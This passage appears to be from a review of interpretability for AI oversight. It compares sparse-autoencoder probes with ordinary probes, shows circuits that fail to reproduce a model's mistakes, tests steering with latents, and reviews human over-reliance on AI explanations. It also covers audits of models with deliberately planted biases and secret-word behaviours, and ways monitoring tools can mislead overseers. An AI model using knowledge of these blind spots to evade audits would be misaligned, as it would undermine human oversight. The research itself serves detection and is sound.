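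These results may understate how useful SAEs are. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such tools better. The SAE was also trained on the ordinary Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours, so it may have had no latent for some of them. And a person might pick up on a clue that an agent failed to use.

Sparse features work best when the model's secret is a single concept. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", a sparse feature for "smile" was strongly active at several points in the model's answer. The secret word also often stood out when the researchers translated the activations directly into likely next words, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

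How researchers plant a behaviour also affects what tools reveal about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 medical models with planted biases. Among the models with a gender bias, the auditing agent's translations of activations into words revealed less about the bias when the model had kept more of its original conversational quality (ρ = −0.40). A tool that works well on clumsily altered models may therefore work less well on a fault that arose in ordinary training.

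### Simpler methods often find the same faults

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. An overseer could use one to detect deception or a harmful request. The SAE probes used up to 128 latents, while the ordinary probes used the activations themselves.

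For each dataset, the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new examples, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates. An SAE probe did best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average performance. SAE probes did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

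Sparser SAEs also made worse probes, although a lower L0 had improved autointerp scores in SAEBench. A shorter description may be easier to read because it leaves out information that a probe needs.

Reading the latents helped the researchers find faults in the data. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences that activated it were ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. In another dataset, which mixed human and AI writing, a punctuation latent helped the researchers notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts.

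An ordinary probe could have revealed both problems. The first dataset's probe also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and the other dataset's probe responded most to punctuation when the researchers ran it on unrelated text. However, the latent classified the mislabelled sentences much more accurately than the ordinary probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues add that an SAE can separate several features that one probe would combine.

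A latent's label can also mislead an overseer. One latent detected text about Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, did so almost perfectly in English but did not activate at all on the equivalent French phrase. An overseer relying on these labels would have ignored the Italy latent and trusted the living-room latent too much.

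### Compact circuits leave out the mistakes

A small circuit can explain how a model succeeds at a task without explaining why it sometimes fails. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using a task in which GPT-2 chooses which of two people is receiving something. They compared each circuit's answers with GPT-2's, separately for sentences GPT-2 got right and those it got wrong.

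Four circuits, tested with the rest of the model held at its average activation, matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit that researchers originally found by hand, which has 26 attention heads, reproduced 15.2% of the model's mistakes. There are only two possible answers, so the circuit chose the right name on the other 84.8%, and someone using it to predict the model would wrongly expect a correct answer in those cases.

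An average score hides this problem because mistakes are rare. GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on one test set of 26,000 sentences, so a "circuit" that always gave the right answer would have agreed with the model more than 99% of the time.

The mistakes that the hand-made circuit failed to reproduce came partly from components it left out. Zhang and colleagues added 63 nodes to the circuit, each representing one head at one position in the sentence. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes in that test set, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. To find a model's faults, an overseer may need to see the components that seem unnecessary when the model succeeds.

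The gap does not appear on every task. On a task that involved completing code documentation, one circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. On some multiple-choice questions, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared only answers with similar levels of model uncertainty, but it remained on the GPT-2 task.

### Readable latents are not always useful for fixing faults

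An overseer who finds a fault may want to correct it by changing the responsible latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with high autointerp scores are better for this kind of steering. They amplified latents in three language models, and a language model judged whether the resulting text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

Across their 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between autointerp and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This is Kendall's coefficient, which is calculated as

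(pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

if there are no ties. In about 65% of pairs, then, the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better for steering, when chance would give 50%.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520, though only the first was statistically significant. Each group had only 15 SAEs across three language models, so differences between the models may account for some of the pattern.

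Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which roughly doubled the steering scores. They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering then disappears. But their coefficient for this, −0.07, relates autointerp scores to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering scores after selection. If selection helped readable and unreadable SAEs equally, the original weak link could remain.

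In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), steering with SAE features corrected none of a model's errors in a medical test. Qwen 2.5 7B was given descriptions of patients and missed 79 of 144 emergencies and other hazards, although an ordinary probe of its activations could distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers found 3,695 SAE latents associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in the cases the model had recognised, but this had no effect. Adding a single direction, computed from the difference between recognised and missed hazards, corrected 19 of the errors but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

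However, this is a poor test of sparse features. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on fewer than 63,000 tokens, whereas Marks and colleagues used about 2 billion. The Basu SAE also had 1,455 active latents per token, far too many for anyone to read.

### Predicting the AI and using its advice

Even if people can predict a model from its explanations, they may not use those explanations when they have a decision to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two situations. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and for each one an AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers had scripted the AI to be wrong a quarter of the time. It explained itself in one of two ways:

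- by showing four photographs of meals that it considered similar
- by listing the main ingredients that it had recognised

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations. The table gives trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
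|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Neither the prediction test nor people's preferences showed which explanations helped them catch more errors. People predicted the AI equally well whether it showed similar meals or listed ingredients. When they made the decisions themselves, they caught significantly more of its errors with similar meals (p = 0.01). In the second experiment, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although participants missed more of its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

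They suggest that mental effort explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can make a decision by accepting its recommendation. Checking a list of ingredients requires thinking about how fatty each one is, and people may have skipped that step. In a follow-up study, 11 people thought aloud while deciding, and most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention.

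Explanations still helped overall. People made the right decision 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation.

The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, not a longer and a shorter version of the same kind. Still, it suggests caution about studies of sparsity that measure only how well people predict a model, such as the test of sparse image classifiers in which workers guessed which photograph the model scored highest.

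### Confidence and over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that long written explanations can cause it, because people believe a plausible account without checking it closely. Short explanations don't reliably prevent this. The ingredient lists were short, and so was the three-number apartment formula, which often left people closer to a badly inflated price. But in the email study, people who saw a short explanation made up of six concepts caught more of the model's errors.

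The reader's experience of AI also matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, people without experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time if it gave a written explanation. For people with experience, the figure was 36.9% with written explanations and 59.0% with bar charts. An explanation that works for researchers may therefore mislead eventual users who have no experience of AI.

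Asking people how confident they are does little to reveal over-reliance. In a human study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Confidence was only about 0.1 points lower when the AI's advice was wrong. People in all three groups also reported relying on the AI about equally.

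Distrust may prompt people to look for errors more than an explanation does. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.43) and somewhat more likely to use its explanations (r = 0.26). People who trusted it less turned to the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't show that making people more suspicious would make them more accurate.

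A more direct remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which this improved final decisions more than any approach that let people see the answer first. In the apartment study, showing the coefficients no longer did harm when people had estimated the price themselves beforehand.
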